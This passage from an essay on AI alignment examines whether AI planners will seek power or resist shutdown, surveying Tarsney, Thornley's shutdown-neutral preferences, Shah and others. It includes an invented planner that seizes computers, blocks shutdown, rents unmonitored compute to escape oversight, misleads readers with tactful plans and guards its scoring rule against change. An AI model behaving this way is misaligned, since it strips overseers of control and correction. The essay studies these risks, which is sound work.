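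The 2021 paper partly anticipates this in a footnote, acknowledging that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. The theorem still holds, but "most goals" can't be read as "most AIs". To predict what AIs will do, a researcher would have to know which goals training tends to produce. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar narrowed the possibilities to goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training, and argued that an agent with such a goal would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result is also mathematical, and it assumes that the agent learns such a goal.

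### Biases without guarantees

Gallow grants the assumption, which Thorstad rejects, that an AI's desires are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives each way the world could turn out a number representing how much she desires it. The numbers all have the same expected value, each is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it, and knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest.

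In any single decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two options, even if one would bring her money or keep her alive. With three or more options, some can still be more likely than others to be the one she most prefers. Gallow finds three biases of this general kind, though two appear only when Sia makes a series of choices.

One is towards options that leave less to chance. The expected value of a gamble is an average over its possible results, and averages vary less than single numbers do. If the numbers all come from the same normal distribution, and an option leads to outcome *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its expected value varies in proportion to

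$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i p_i^{2}}$$

This is 1 for a guaranteed result and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two results. The guaranteed option is therefore more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources leaves less to chance. Sia might leave more to chance by making herself more intelligent, because she cannot foresee what her more intelligent self would choose.

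Sia is also biased towards choices that lead to further choices. Suppose she must take one of ten prizes, offered one per day. The first prize is the best only one time in ten, so she will pass it up nine times in ten. This is the same arithmetic as in the theorem, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if she survives. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. It is also unclear whether getting rid of people would give her more choices, since other agents often force decisions on her.

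The last bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia will choose between *a* and *b* tomorrow, and that changing her desires today would make her choose *a*. If she keeps them, she can choose whichever she prefers. Even if she also cares whether her desires change, she is comparing the larger of two random numbers with a third, so keeping her desires is the better option two times in three. Gallow finds desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

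None of the biases makes a particular act likely. Someone who has to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

A critic who agreed with that conclusion still objected to the model, because in practice similar outcomes tend to have similar value to an agent. Sia's desires are also unusually varied. They can be about which option she takes as well as what it leads to, so the model in effect allows preferences about conduct. For example, she might decline to seize power because she would rather not interrupt her calculations. An AI that cared only about the number of paperclips in a thousand years would have far fewer reasons to turn down resources.

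Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is controversial. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons its goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it has, because by the time it would fail, it no longer has that goal. In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down cake on Tuesday. Their argument is only about whether an agent is rational in taking the means to its goals, not whether it had good reasons for those goals.

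A commenter replied that Ronya should judge the future by her present goal. If she wants to turn down cake as rarely as possible, dropping the goal leads to one failure and keeping it leads to none. Southan answered that she would fail by "the goal" but never by "her goal", since she would have dropped it by then. Southan's argument may be right about what rationality requires, but it offers little reassurance about an AI that scores futures by its current goal, as Omohundro's chess robot does. That AI would count future lost games as failures even if its later self didn't mind losing them.

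### Tarsney's qualified defence of convergence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) replied to Gallow and to *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He thinks the idea of convergence contains an important truth, and he defends it with fewer assumptions about what the agent wants and the situation it faces than Turner and colleagues made.

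Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. In the simplest case, one position is more powerful than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. An agent that maximises expected utility can never do worse in the more powerful position, and with some goals it will do better. If the agent's goal is random, it is more likely than not to choose that position. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the more powerful position, whatever its goal.

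Survival usually fits this definition, because a surviving agent can choose to do nothing, as a destroyed one would, or do something else. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money and computing power fit less exactly, since to meet the definition they would have to help with every possible goal.

These results also imply that an agent will take risks to gain power. Suppose it expects a utility of 0.5 if it stays where it is, 0.9 if it reaches a more powerful position, and 0 if it tries to reach that position and fails. It will try as long as the chance of failure is below about 44%.

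Tarsney admits that real choices seldom fit the definition, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In a second position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half and leave the other three with a sixth each. An agent that likes three outcomes equally and hates the fourth prefers the first position, where it can rule the fourth out. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is a half instead of a third, so neither position is more powerful for both agents.

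The argument for convergence is most useful when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent that maximises expected utility would be tempted to seek such power, unless it already expected to do very well or would lose a great deal by trying. Tarsney expects convergence to predict much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from having such power and seeking power carries great risks.

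Tarsney also considers whether an AI might be averse to seeking power itself. If it might, nobody could be certain that it would choose the option that gives it more power. But people who know nothing about its preferences have no more reason to expect an aversion to power-seeking than an attraction to it. The two possibilities might cancel out, leaving the AI more likely than not to choose power. Tarsney calls this a natural supposition and says that the subject needs a separate paper.

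His remark is a good answer to anyone who hopes that an AI will just happen to have scruples, but not to Byrnes, who wants developers to give an AI mixed preferences on purpose. If they partly succeed, people are no longer ignorant of what the AI prefers. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of real AIs will be close to random. He also says that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

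### Human control as a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, defends a version of convergence that does not involve counting goals. Suppose an AI has a goal that takes time to achieve, and is sure that the goal is right and that it is pursuing that goal competently. If people can cancel the goal at any moment, the AI expects to achieve less of it, so it has a reason to make cancellation less likely, whether the goal is paperclips or human happiness.

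Clark thinks that caring about people would remove only part of this incentive. An AI that wants people to flourish will not kill them, but it might control them so that they never use their veto. Suppose a thousand people hold the off-switch in a world of eight billion, and the AI adds up everyone's welfare. Even if controlling those thousand people made their lives worthless, the total would fall by only about one part in eight million.

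Clark says the argument holds only under certain conditions. An AI that thought people might correct its mistakes would have a reason to keep the veto. Clark also concedes to Gallow that showing the direction of an incentive without its size is not a prediction. The argument assumes that the AI can rank all its options on a single scale, and Clark acknowledges that a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley avoids the argument by dropping this assumption.

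### An agent that is neutral about when it is shut down

In 2025, Thornley developed a proposal to train an AI to have preferences only between histories of equal length. A history here is everything that happens from when the AI starts until it is shut down. The AI might prefer a ten-day history with more paperclips to a ten-day history with fewer, but it would have no preference between any ten-day history and any eleven-day one. Thornley defines having no preference as choosing between the two at random.

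Having no preference between the two histories is different from valuing them equally. If an AI valued them equally, one extra paperclip in the longer history would make it prefer that history and give it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley illustrates the difference with ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none when chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No set of numerical scores can represent all three attitudes. Thornley's AI would have no preference between histories of different lengths, however good or bad either became.

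In practice, an AI can rarely be sure when it will be shut down, so it has to choose between gambles. Thornley argues that a competent agent will not pay to shift probability between things it has no preference between, just as nobody would bribe an ice-cream seller to rig a draw among flavours they had no preference between. He gives the example of an AI that cares only about paperclips and can either allow shutdown or spend resources on resisting it:

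| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's AI compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown. It behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect when shutdown happens, much as a person might plan a career without trying to change the date of their death.

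This AI can still plan for results. If it preferred, among histories of equal length, those with more money in its user's bank account, it could look for good investments. Thornley and his colleagues have tried training such preferences by giving an agent less reward if it keeps choosing histories of the same length. This worked in simple agents trained by reinforcement learning. Thornley presents the idea as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an AI good goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

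The AI might still build a paperclip factory on top of its only off-switch because that is the most convenient site. It might also take its success in resisting shutdown as evidence that it is powerful enough to make many more paperclips, in which case neither resisting nor not resisting would be better for both lengths. Thornley thinks that developers can deal with the first problem by providing several off-switches, and that the second would rarely lead the AI to put much effort into resisting. The AI might also build other AIs that don't share its neutrality, though he expects this to be difficult to do and fairly easy to notice.

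If the proposal works, it is a counterexample to the claim that any capable planner with goals in the world will resist shutdown. The AI in the example has no scruples and wants only paperclips. A gap in its preferences keeps it from resisting. Turner, Gallow, Tarsney and Clark all rule out such gaps by giving every outcome a numerical value. But the counterexample covers only resisting shutdown, which is one of several convergent means. For a history of any given length, more money and factories would still lead to more paperclips, so Thornley's AI would have the usual reasons to acquire them.

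## Does convergence follow from the search alone? A worked test

In Thornley's paperclip example, an AI's planning ability stays the same but its preferences change, and it makes a different choice. The same method can test whether instrumental convergence follows from outcome search alone. The planner below is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Three tasks scored on success alone

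Suppose a company runs a planner on three unrelated tasks: designing a longer-lasting battery, forecasting floods on a river, and drawing up a railway timetable. The planner finds two plans for each task. Under the supervised plan, it uses the computers the company gave it, and people can stop it at any time. Under the takeover plan, it seizes other computers without permission and blocks any attempt to shut it down. The takeover plan is more likely to succeed at each task because the extra computing power helps and nobody can halt the work.

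| Task | Chance of success, supervised plan | Chance of success, takeover plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Flood forecast | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Timetable | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

If the planner scores plans on success alone, it picks the takeover plan for all three goals. This is instrumental convergence, because different goals lead to the same means. The planner in the example has no feelings, no wish to survive and no goal that lasts from one task to the next. Like Yudkowsky's time machine, it only has to find what works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that behaviour people describe as power-seeking can be the best choice under a criterion that gives no weight to power itself.

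According to the same paper, such a comparison must use each plan's chance of success if the planner chooses it, which past records may not reveal. Successful battery projects may usually have had many computers, but perhaps only because rich companies can afford both computers and good engineers. The chances must also reflect each plan's drawbacks. Suppose the company installs monitoring that stops one takeover in five, and a stopped takeover fails at its task. The takeover plan's chances fall to 0.76, 0.68 and about 0.78. The planner now prefers supervision for the battery and the timetable, and seizes computers only for the flood forecast.

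So even a planner that values nothing but success will seek power only when doing so makes success more likely. The rest of the example leaves out the monitoring and assumes that seeking power does make success more likely.

### Adding conduct to the score

Now change the scoring rule and nothing else:

$$\text{score} = \text{chance of success} + w \times \text{conduct}$$

The supervised plan gets 1 for conduct and the takeover plan gets 0. The weight *w* sets how much conduct counts. This is a simple version of the correctable paperclip maximiser that Byrnes proposed in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*.

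When *w* is 0.1, the planner accepts supervision for the timetable but still seizes computers for the other two tasks. When *w* is 0.2, it seizes them only for the flood forecast. Once *w* exceeds 0.25, it chooses the supervised plan for all three tasks. The planner still considers the same plans and makes the same predictions about them, so its search is as good as before. Raising *w* removes the convergence without changing the search, so convergence does not follow from the search alone.

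The takeover plan is still more likely to succeed, and the planner still counts that in its favour. In a reply to *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, Byrnes wrote that caring about the future leads to instrumental convergence unless concerns of another kind override it. In the example, conduct overrides it because the planner can gain at most 1 from success, so any weight above 1 on conduct would defeat every plan with a conduct mark of 0. If the planner instead added up paperclips without limit, a takeover that produced enough extra paperclips would outweigh conduct, whatever weight the designers gave it.

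The conduct marks have been accurate so far. Suppose the planner finds another plan for the battery. It would rent computers from an outside firm with money from its approved budget and move the work there, beyond the reach of the company's monitoring and off-switch. This rental plan succeeds with probability 0.93. An accurate judge would give it a low mark because it removes supervision. But the planner learned its concept of good conduct from cases of theft and open defiance. The rental plan involves neither, so the planner gives it 0.9.

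This is a nearest unblocked strategy, and the weight that ruled out the takeover does not rule it out. The table gives each plan's total score for the battery task at three weights.

| Plan | *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 | *w* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1.80 | 2.80 | 20.80 |
| Takeover | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Rental, conduct mark 0.9 | 1.83 | 2.73 | 18.93 |
| Rental, conduct mark 0.99 | 1.92 | 2.91 | 20.73 |
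| Rental, conduct mark 1 | 1.93 | 2.93 | 20.93 |

If *c* is the mark that the planner gives the rental plan, the supervised plan beats it only when

$$w > \frac{0.93-0.80}{1-c}$$

The weight has to exceed 1.3 if the plan's mark is 0.9, and 13 if the mark is 0.99. If the planner finds nothing wrong with the plan and gives it a mark of 1, no weight is enough, because the plan then scores the same on conduct as the supervised plan and ranks higher because of its extra success.

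Very large weights cause a different problem. Suppose the supervised plan would inconvenience another team in the laboratory, so the planner scores its conduct 0.9 instead of 1. Doing nothing has no chance of success but scores 1 for conduct. Once *w* exceeds 8, the planner does nothing. A company that raised the weight to 13 to rule out a cleverly disguised plan would therefore get no battery designs.

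Byrnes suggested combining the two judgements with a weighted average "or something more complicated". One alternative is to multiply success by conduct. The takeover plan then scores 0, however effective it is. The supervised plan scores 0.80, and the rental plan, with a conduct mark of 0.9, wins with about 0.84. Another alternative is a strict filter, which would discard every plan with a conduct mark below, say, 0.95 and compare the rest on success. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats hard constraints this way, as limits on which policies are available. The filter rejects the rental plan if its conduct mark is 0.9 but allows it if the mark is 0.99. All three methods depend on how accurately the planner judges the plans it finds.

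The strength of the search matters here. Suppose the planner mistakenly gives a perfect mark to one unsupervised plan in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent of each other. If it looks at ten such plans, the chance that at least one will wrongly get a perfect mark is about 1%. If it looks at a thousand, the chance is about 63%, and if it looks at ten thousand, it is nearly certain. Not all of these wrongly marked plans will beat the supervised plan on success, but a stronger search will also find more that do. Yudkowsky's side can fairly claim that a better search makes the same flaw in a scoring rule more dangerous. That claim still depends on the rule having a flaw that effective plans can exploit.

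### Limiting what the planner can do

If the company's software accepted only recipes for batteries, a planner that scores plans on success alone could no longer seize or rent computers, so it would pick the recipe most likely to work. Chess programs are safe for much the same reason. Although their scoring rules include nothing about human control, they can only choose chess moves.

People disagree about whether this means that chess programs have no goals. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post from February 2026, points out that a chess program does not look for more games to win or set traps aimed at a weaker opponent, and that it neither protests nor cheats in return if its opponent makes an illegal move. Someone who works at MIRI replied that chess programs do pursue a goal, and that they are safe because they have few possible actions. If a system has few enough possible outputs, people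 can list them all in advance and check whether any is dangerous, but nobody can do this for a system that can write any program or send any message.

The post's author thought that narrow training mattered more than the number of outputs. A language model could learn to play chess very well without acquiring a goal of winning elsewhere, because nothing in its training would reward that goal. Many utility functions look like "trying to win" when the only options are legal moves, but only a few of them would still look like that in the wider world.

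If every recipe available to the battery planner has a conduct mark of 1, the conduct term adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change the ranking. The company could watch the planner choose recipes for years without learning whether *w* was 0 or 10. With internet access, the planner would seize computers if *w* were 0 but not if it were 10. Good behaviour or a lack of wider ambition in a planner with few options is therefore weak evidence about what it would do with more.

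Limits on actions also work only if the programmers know what the actions can do. One online commenter imagined a chess program that learns how to direct its own search. If it searches very widely early in a game, it may use up the computer's memory, and the operating system may then close other programs to free some. The chess program can then search more positions and win more often, so training could reinforce the habit. It would have learned to take resources from other programs even though it has no information about them and makes only legal chess moves. The example is speculative and concerns only one kind of software.

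### Writing the plan down

Suppose instead that the planner can consider any plan but can only print the best one. It ranks plans solely by how likely each would be to succeed if somebody carried it out. It then prints the takeover plan for all three tasks.

Convergence still appears in what the planner writes, but the planner has not seized a computer, and its owners can discard the text. If they read it carefully, they become the judges of conduct, and their mistakes will matter just as the planner's did. They would reject the takeover plan at once, but might see nothing wrong with renting some computers.

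The result depends on exactly what the planner scores. Ngo distinguished between finding a plan that would reach a goal and trying to reach it, and a small change to the example turns one into the other. Let the planner choose what to print by predicting what will happen after people read it. Suppose the owners would carry out the takeover plan one time in ten and the supervised plan every time, and would carry out the rental plan 95 times in a hundred if the planner described it tactfully. The chances that each page leads to a better battery are now

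- takeover plan: 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095
- supervised plan: 1 × 0.80 = 0.80
- rental plan, described tactfully: 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.88

The planner prints the tactful description. It now has a reason to mislead its readers. A planner that scores imaginary executions of its plans has no such reason, because the readers' reactions don't affect the score. Both planners use outcome search and can only print text, but they score different outcomes.

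### End states and whole histories

The conduct term worked because it depended on how the planner reached its result. With *h* again for the course of events that follows from a plan, and *s(h)* for the state of the world at the end, a planner with only future-state preferences uses a score of the form

$$S(h) = u(s(h))$$

In the first version of the example, *u* is 1 if the end state contains a better battery and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score is then just the chance of success. The second version uses

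$$S(h) = u(s(h)) + w\,c(h)$$

where *c(h)* is a mark for conduct that can depend on everything that happened along the way.

Asking only whether people are in control at the end would keep the simpler form, but a plan that seizes power could still score highest, which is why Byrnes insisted on the word "remain". The planner could seize the computers, design the battery and hand everything back. If this plan succeeded with probability 0.94, it would score 0.94 + *w*, against 0.80 + *w* for the supervised plan, so it would score higher at every weight.

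Letting scores depend on histories creates a different problem for predicting behaviour. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) discussed a popular argument that advanced AIs will be dangerous. The argument starts from theorems that suggest an agent misses opportunities, by its own standards, unless it maximises the expected value of some utility function. A superintelligent AI would not make mistakes that humans could spot, so it should look to us like an agent that maximises expected utility. Many people think such agents are dangerous.

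Shah replied that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function over histories. Take an agent and write down what it would do after every possible sequence of events. Then define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent would take action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *h* is the history so far. The agent earns one point at every step, and no other behaviour could earn more. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both maximise a utility function of this kind, and nobody can trick either into losing something it values. So we learn nothing about what an AI will do from the fact that it maximises some function of histories. The company's planner would fit that description whether it always accepted supervision or always seized computers.

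In Byrnes's everyday example, a pizza customer pays one cent for each of a hundred swaps. Judged only by the end state, the swaps are a pure loss, because the customer has the same pizza and a dollar less. But if the customer would pay five cents to watch the waiter make each trip, the hundred trips are worth five dollars and cost only one.

The best-known of these theorems, by John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, covers choices between gambles. As Shah points out, if the world contained no chance, the theorem would require little more than consistent ranking, so an agent that prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* must prefer *A* to *C*. It would be surprising if that requirement led an agent to take over. The theorem describes how an agent should handle uncertainty once it has preferences, and those preferences may be about snapshots of the world, whole histories or anything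 else.

One commenter pointed out that a planner trying to maximise the points in this construction might resist shutdown so that it could keep twitching. Suppose the owner of the twitching robot will switch it off after ten steps. Twitching until then earns ten points. If the robot spent one step disabling the switch, it would lose a point but could then twitch for longer and earn more than ten in total. The construction can avoid this by giving no further points after the first departure from the expected behaviour, and Shah said he had been assuming a run with no end. The actual robot will not disable its switch either way, because a random number generator drives its motors and the utility function only describes the resulting movements.

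An argument for convergence therefore needs a premise about what the AI scores and whether it uses the score to choose. Shah accepts one such premise. He would usually expect goal-directed behaviour from an AI that contains an explicit utility function and maximises its expected value, because a function that someone can write down or store must be fairly simple. This is reasonable, but a simple function can still take conduct into account. The planner's second scoring rule has only one more term than its first, although that term may depend on a complicated concept of good conduct.

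Other arguments restrict the score differently. Omohundro starts with systems that have goals and try to accomplish them by acting in the world. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states in their theorem, and Tarsney describes an agent's final goals by the utilities it assigns to final outcomes. Even restricting the score to end states would not guarantee convergence, because a planner could want to end up switched off, with every computer in its owner's hands. The usual arguments add the premise that such goals are rare, or that an AI is unlikely to have one.

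Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the coherence arguments remain relevant despite Shah's point, because they could describe a pressure on agents to become more goal-directed. Another critic said that training rewards later results and would weed out an AI that ran in circles for fun. These replies may supply the missing premise, but it would then come from how AIs develop and what people reward them for, not from the mathematics of expected utility.

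### Whether a scoring rule is already a motive

Someone who thinks power-seeking requires a motive could object that the planner in the example has one, because it always has a scoring rule. Whether a scoring rule counts as a motive depends on how "motive" is defined.

If whatever ranks an agent's plans counts as a terminal motivation, then a planner has a motive whenever it searches, because a search needs some way to rank what it finds. Outcome search then can't exist without motivation, and it is pointless to ask which of them causes power-seeking. But it still doesn't follow that the AI values outcomes and little or nothing else, as the motive claim holds, because a planner's motive can also give a large weight to conduct.

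Suppose instead that a terminal motivation has to be something the agent cares about for its own sake, and would still care about if nobody had asked it to. The example gives no reason to think that the planner has one. The company supplies a target for each task, and the planner drops it when the task is over. Yet the planner still seizes computers when it scores only success. On this reading, Yudkowsky is right that the danger doesn't depend on an inner wish, and people who say that an AI cannot seek power without real desires are wrong.

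The planner makes the same choices under both definitions. Two people who agree about its scoring rule, its options and its chances of success will predict the same behaviour, and any argument about whether it "really wants" the computers is about the meaning of "wants". Much of the argument over chess programs is also about definitions. *Chess bots do not have goals* says that a system has a goal if a simple description predicts what it does, including outside the game. The MIRI employee counts winning as a goal because the program pursues it within the game. Both agree that the program is harmless. The paper also considers a looser definition, on which a system is goal-oriented if it moves towards something more than away from it. A superintelligent AI will trivially be goal-oriented in this sense, so the label is little help in predicting what it will do in the long run.

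Some of the disagreement is about facts, including how much of the future a planner's score covers. Suppose the planner scores only success, and the company announces that it will set *w* to 1 after the battery task. If the score covers only the current task, the change doesn't affect it, because the battery will be finished by then. If the score covers all three tasks, the change lowers the total the planner expects. Under its present scoring rule, it would expect 0.85 + 0.97 = 1.82 successes from the remaining two tasks. Under the new rule, it would accept supervision and expect only 0.60 + 0.90 = 1.50. The difference of 0.32 gives it a reason to stop the company from changing the rule, or to hide its preferences until the company can no longer change it. Both versions of the planner search equally well and would seize computers for the battery task, but only the one whose score covers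 all three tasks has this reason to protect its scoring rule between tasks.

It also matters how much, if at all, the score depends on conduct, and how well the AI recognises bad conduct in plans nobody anticipated. In the example, Yudkowsky and Byrnes would disagree about the size of *w* and about whether the rental plan gets a mark of 0.1 or 0.99. The arithmetic works with either answer, because these values depend on the particular AI.

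## What trained systems show about search and motive

A trained neural network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers, without the written scoring rule that an inventor can give a planner. To find out how such a system searches and what motivates it, researchers can examine the activity inside the network, or change the system's situation and see whether its behaviour changes.

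### Networks that learned to look ahead

Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, combines a neural network with a search that programmers wrote. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network takes in a position and gives each move a probability in a single pass, and nobody programmed it to look ahead.

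The researchers chose tactical puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to judge without thinking ahead. They replaced the network's activity for one square of the board with activity from a different position and measured how much worse its answer became. The effect was unusually large for squares where a piece would land later in the best line. Cutting a single link that carried information between squares also had an outsized effect on the network's chance of finding the right move. A simple probe trained on the network's activity predicted the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time.

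This is good evidence of prediction, but outcome search also requires comparing options, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network does consider several possible sequences of moves. It could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this ability varied greatly between positions.

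The search doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, which the network seems to solve partway through its computation but gets wrong in its final answer. The network still looked ahead, but other tendencies from training overrode the search, so predicting the move from the search alone would have given the wrong answer. This gives a little support to Byrnes's idea that results can be one of several influences on a choice, although a bad chess habit overrode the search here, rather than a moral concern.

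Chess may favour looking ahead more than most activities do, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge. Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, favours it too. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of how the game works. Earlier research had shown that it behaved as if it planned. Bush and colleagues looked for the plans themselves, in three steps:

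1. They trained probes to detect concepts that would be useful for planning, such as the direction in which the agent will push a box from a given square.
2. They watched the agent form plans out of these concepts before it moved.
3. They altered the plans inside the network, and the agent followed the altered versions.

The third step matters most, because a probe can detect information that a network never uses.

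In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a simpler kind of planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity represented possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green".

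None of these experiments identifies a terminal motivation. Leela's training favoured moves that win, but its network may only be computing which move is strongest, without valuing a win. Christiano's test would be to ask the same system to steer towards something else, which is impossible with Leela because its network takes no instructions. Leela has only ever had one task, so its behaviour fits both a search bound to that task and a standing goal. The same is true of the Sokoban agent, since Bush and colleagues changed its plans but not its goal. The rhyming experiment comes closest to Christiano's test. The model wrote towards a new word as readily as the old one, which suggests that its target lasts for one line.

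### The Riemann hypothesis

Studies like these have covered small networks and short stretches of text. For harder tasks, the evidence comes from what AI systems achieve and how they go about it. Ngo's ladder included proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and he guessed that an AI could do this without being dangerous.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge, a mathematician, on how he and Claude divided the work on the proof, which he released on 20 November 2026. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. For example, it proposed repeating one construction about √X times to control a sum of length X, a step that Alpöge expected to astonish other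 mathematicians. The timeline in his announcement runs from 6 October, with a related result from OpenAI, to 16 November. Forecasters had recently put the likely date of a proof at 2035.

Anthropic described an earlier attempt, in which a staff member told an unreleased version of Claude to seriously try to solve the problem. It didn't find a proof, but it made progress on a related question. The hypothesis says that all of a certain infinite set of points lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%.

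Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A search for whatever a checker will accept might find a flaw in the checker instead of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists the precautions taken against this by the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib. They used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. They ran several proof checkers, two of which have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false proof. They also worked from an inert copy, so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 of the proof's modules compiled without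 errors and that its main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms.

In the battery example, the judge's idea of good conduct was too loose to rule out renting outside computers. These checkers miss very little, so it was fairly safe to judge the proof on its result alone. Few other tasks on Ngo's ladder have a judge this strict. For example, no program can confirm that someone has founded a billion-dollar company in an acceptable way.

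Ngo's guess has held up so far, since AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis without taking over the world. But when Ngo noted that humans had taken over the world first, one commenter pointed out that the order in which a species does things may reflect its interests as well as its abilities. The same caution applies to AI, because developers ask their models for proofs and try to train them not to seize power.

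Yudkowsky also took the proof as a warning, but about capability. He wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI more often than any other problem. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. His warning is about how strong the search has become, and it leaves open what goals the search serves. Alpöge supplied the problem, so a goal limited to that task is enough to explain Claude's part in the work. But a model that also had a standing goal of its own might have written the same proof.

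### Longer tasks and the forecast of 2023

Soares's argument was about long tasks full of surprises, and a proof may not be one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to such tasks. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour, measured mostly on software tasks.

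Time horizons have grown quickly since then. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that one Claude model had reached about five hours and that its successor, released two and a half months later, had reached about twelve. She had predicted roughly 24 hours by the end of the year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers people can check, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

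The individual figures are rough. The twelve-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

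In 2023, one of Soares's critics predicted that AIs would manage long tasks without "general, cross-situational goal-directedness", which is close to what this discussion calls a standing goal. AIs can now largely manage long tasks, at least in software. As Soares predicted, an agent that finishes such a task wants its target in his behaviourist sense.

The second half, whether a system wants things, is harder to check. A time horizon measures success at tasks, and an agent that takes a new target from each prompt can succeed as often as one with its own goal. Because there was no agreed measure, the critic was willing to let a panel of AI researchers rate how much a system seemed to want things. A commenter proposed two conditions for calling an AI "goal agnostic", both of which a calculator meets. The first is that nobody can usefully describe the AI as having unconditional preferences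 about the outside world. The second is that a random sample of its behaviour is very unlikely to be that of a powerful agent that resists correction.

The commenter thought that language models trained only to predict text mostly met them too, but that agents trained by reinforcement on rare or distant rewards did not. That distinction matters more now, because Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. The systems with the longest time horizons are therefore less like the ones that made the critic's prediction seem safe in 2023.

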